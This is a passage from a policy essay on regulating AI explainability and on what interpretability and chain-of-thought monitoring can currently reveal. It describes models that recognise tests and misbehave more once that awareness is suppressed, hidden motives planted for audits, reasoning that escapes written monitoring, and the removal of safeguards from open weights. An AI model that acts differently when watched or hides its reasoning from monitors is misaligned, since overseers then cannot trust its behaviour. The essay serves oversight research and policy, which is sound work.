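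Evidence from other classrooms is similar. Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools, concludes in its 2025 review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* that general chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without structured support. FutureEd describes the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning.

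### What an understandability rule should test

A law can easily require an explanation, and a language model can supply one for every decision at almost no cost. The EU's duties towards deployers set a better goal, because they call for results that the people using a high-risk system can interpret. A regulator has to test those people to find out whether they can. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that what counts as interpretable "should be defined by user behavior", not by what seems clear to the person who built the model.

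For software that screens job applicants, a tester could recruit professional screeners and give them past applications for which independent reviewers agreed on the right decision. Some would see the software's recommendation with its explanation, and others would see only the recommendation. The regulator should choose the applications, since a developer could pick ones where its software makes only obvious mistakes.

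The results for right and wrong recommendations should be reported separately. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates found in the entrance-exam study. Adding an argument in favour of the AI's answer would raise people's share of correct judgments from 59% to 71%, but lower the share of wrong answers they catch from 46% to 42%. A regulator who looked only at overall accuracy would approve an explanation that made people worse at noticing errors.

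Such a test would need more than 700 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 47% in the share of wrong answers people accept. Palod and colleagues had about 100. A developer with thousands of business customers could afford a test that large, but a small firm might need a regulator or an industry body to run it.

Asking users whether an explanation helped would be cheaper but much less reliable. In the entrance-exam study, people rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the model's actual written reasoning. Yet the arguments had been written separately, after the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for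 their decision before showing the AI's. But people liked those designs least, so a company that relied on customer ratings would probably drop them.

An explanation that works for one audience may fail for another. Participants in the entrance-exam study who said they already knew an answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% of the time after reading both sides. For those who couldn't solve the problem, reading both sides raised the figure from 47% to 57%. These subgroups are small, but the difference between them is a reason to test explanations on the people a rule is meant to help. For someone refused a loan, the test is whether, after reading the explanation, they can find a mistake in the bank's data or say what would have changed the decision, because they don't have to decide whether to accept the AI's advice.

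## How far current models can be inspected and understood

An explanation of a loan decision can help the applicant find a mistake in the bank's data and still be wrong about how the software reached the decision. Checking the explanation requires examining the software itself. This takes minutes for a one-page scorecard, but specialists can so far trace only some of a large language model's behaviour to its causes. A law can't make a company give better explanations than its specialists can produce.

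### Why reading the code doesn't help

The code that runs a language model is an ordinary program that turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them. It would look much the same whether the model was honest or dishonest. The difference is in the parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that the program multiplies by. Nobody writes these, so a programmer who read OpenAI's code would not have found an instruction to flatter people. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them so that the model predicts text better and, later, gets higher scores for its responses.

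Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth, but they don't design the resulting structure. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* said of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

### Finding a pattern and then changing it

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These are its internal activity, and they differ from one text to the next. Interpretability researchers often study them in three steps:

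1. They record the activations while the model processes many different texts.
2. They look for a pattern that appears with one idea and not with others.
3. They strengthen, weaken or replace the pattern while the model is running, and see whether its behaviour changes as they expected.

The third step is necessary because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how Anthropic inspected its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers looked for patterns in its activations linked to this suspicion, some as simple as the difference between its activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they weakened these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often,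 and weakening some of them raised its misbehaviour rate from zero to as much as 8% or 9%. Random changes had neither effect. Even with the patterns weakened, the model did no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles.

The search is harder when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Early researchers examined individual neurons, a network's small computing units, and found some that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Their leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks store more ideas than they have neurons by making the ideas overlap. Researchers therefore trained other models, called sparse autoencoders, to break each activation down into a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns, though someone still had to work out what each entry meant.

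A newer method describes a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two extra copies of the model they are studying. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no closer than the average activation would be, and 1 means a perfect match. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

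The researchers tested the method by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a line ending in "grab it" and having it write a rhyming line. Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, with the line usually ending in "mouse" or "house" instead. The description had therefore captured some of what influenced the model's choice, though probably not all of it.

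### What researchers can explain so far

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic is using such tools to build monitors for its working systems. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's researchers had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

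Some specialists think this is too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata now works, has done preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's strong positive and strong negative responses separately. They suggest that roughly 90% of these have one main job and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

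In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because almost any random passage is an obvious non-match for a neuron that responds to Colorado. A passage about Utah would be harder to rule out. Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave a lot unexplained, including how the neurons work together to produce a particular output.

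Researchers can more easily measure whether these tools help an investigator. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a small model a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor had to identify the motive without seeing the data that had created it. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

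That is a large improvement, but at this success rate, an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive, and an audit finds 15% of such motives and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden motive is still 8.6%. If the audit found 90% of them, the chance would be about 1%.

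The descriptions can also be false. One from the rhyme experiment quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the theme right and the details wrong. An invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than an invented quotation, which a researcher can check against the text.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that more training makes the descriptions better at predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. A modified method slowed the increase in these details in three families of open models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can make the tools worse at some auditing tasks.

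*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that training rewards any text that lets the second copy reproduce the activation, and text can identify something without explaining it, as a fingerprint can identify a burglar without revealing the motive. The mouse experiment partly addresses this objection, because changing the description's content changed what the model wrote. To support a claim about why a model broke a rule, an investigator would need a similar test or independent evidence, such as the training data.

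### Written reasoning as evidence

An easier way to look for a model's reasons is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. Anyone with access to this text can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect it.

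The attack on Hugging Face suggests that monitoring a model's written reasoning can give early warning of a breach. OpenAI's report on the incident, which Henry quotes, concludes that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. The system was not running at the time, so this is OpenAI's own estimate.

But written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It cites *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and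 colleagues, which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

If greater capability alone makes models better at reasoning without writing it down, a developer may have to give something up to keep the written reasoning informative. A developer competing with others would be reluctant to do that alone.

Tools that read a model's internal activity might make up some of the loss. Anthropic's text descriptions of Claude's internal activity indicated that it was registering a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can verify these figures directly, but they fell when researchers made test scenarios more realistic, as they should if the method works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique to find reasoning that doesn't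 appear in a model's output. But the AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers poorly understand how well they work.

### What outsiders need to see

Much of this research came from company staff, who can examine everything. What outsiders can learn depends on their level of access.

| Access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| **Answers only** | Repeat safety tests and count how often the model misbehaves |
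| **Answers and written reasoning** | Compare what the model did with the reasons it wrote down |
| **Weights** | Read the internal activity, change it and see what happens |
| **Weights, training data and code** | Trace a behaviour to the part of training that caused it |

Outsiders often lack access to even the second level. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what several companies offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic could supply a summary or the full text, but it left the reasoning out by default for its newest models.

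A fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the fourth level matters. The model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language, which anyone with access to its answers could have noticed. One question that it answered in Russian mentioned vodka, but it still answered in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. An outsider with the weights might have discovered that the model was wrongly guessing the user's first language, but only someone with the data could find the faulty examples and remove them.

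Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less to work with. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability. The investigators had no chance to try interpretability tools, though these might not have worked on such a long and complicated episode.

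### Open weights or supervised access

Releasing a model's weights lets the most people inspect it. Goodfire could study the Qwen models because their developer had published the weights, and other researchers can check its results. Size limits who can do this in practice. Kimi K3, another open-weight model that Goodfire has examined, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, about 350 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal the training data, so outsiders could still have missed the cause of the language fault.

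The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall them, even if researchers find a dangerous ability a month later. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Since a developer that waits can still publish later, this is a strong reason to hold back the weights of models whose dangers nobody has measured. The objection is much weaker for older models that are no more capable than those already in circulation, and researchers can develop their methods on these older models.

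Supervised access lets auditors examine the most capable models without the developer releasing them. Auditors work on the developer's premises or servers, use the weights and data there, and take away only their findings. Parts of such a system exist. According to the UK government, its AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose placing independent evaluators inside a developer to test its safety claims. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

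Supervised access lets the developer limit what auditors investigate. OpenAI decided which weeks METR and Redwood Research could investigate, and an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason not to press too hard. Other researchers also can't repeat the work. A law could partly fix these problems by letting a regulator choose the auditors and the scope, and by giving a second team the right to check important findings. Illinois's yearly audits will check whether companies comply with the law, which an auditor could do without examining a model's internals.

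### What a law could demand now

A law could already give auditors of the most capable models the right to see, under supervision, the models' full written reasoning, weights and relevant training data. It could also require developers to keep any model involved in a serious incident available for investigators to run, which would have helped after the attack on Hugging Face.

A transparency rule could require tests of the inspection tools as well as the models. For instance, a regulator could have one team plant a hidden motive in a copy of a model and another team look for it, then publish the success rate. A developer that claimed to have found no sign of hidden motives would have to state how often its methods detect motives known to be present.

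A transparency rule could also require developers to state the limits of what they know. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to do this for a model's written reasoning. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with whether the monitor catches harm, and gives each an indicator that a developer could report. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest of them in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Customers and regulators could compare these reports from one model to the next to see whether a more capable model had become harder to oversee.

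Nobody can fully and accurately explain why a large model gave a particular answer, so no law could obtain such an explanation. A company required to supply one would probably submit a fluent account written by a language model, and the regulator could not reliably check whether it was true.

A company could not tell how close it was to complying with the stricter rule, because interpretability researchers have no agreed test for a complete explanation. Some people would still want the rule because they think it would force companies to do the missing research. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI should not be made more capable in ways that make it less open to scrutiny, and customers alone may not pay for scrutiny. Supporters of the rule could also cite DuPont, which resumed its search for substitutes for CFCs when regulation looked likely. But DuPont's chemists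 had ways to test a substitute, since they could measure whether a new gas cooled a refrigerator and whether it harmed the ozone layer.

Until such a test exists, the rule would ban every large language model, including those used to translate letters or help with homework. A ban might be justified for the most dangerous systems, but governments should then debate it as a ban and enforce it through something inspectors can count, such as chips. Rudin's proposed ban on black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions avoids this problem because it would apply only where a readable model performs equally well.

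For frontier models, a rule with rising targets would keep most of the incentive for research. Before a developer gives a model control of critical infrastructure, a regulator could require auditors to find, say, a third of planted motives, and raise that figure as the tools improve. The auditors would have to choose which motives to plant, because otherwise developers would train their tools to find the ones they expected. If nobody could reach the target, the rule would effectively ban that use, but the developer could still sell the model for everything else.
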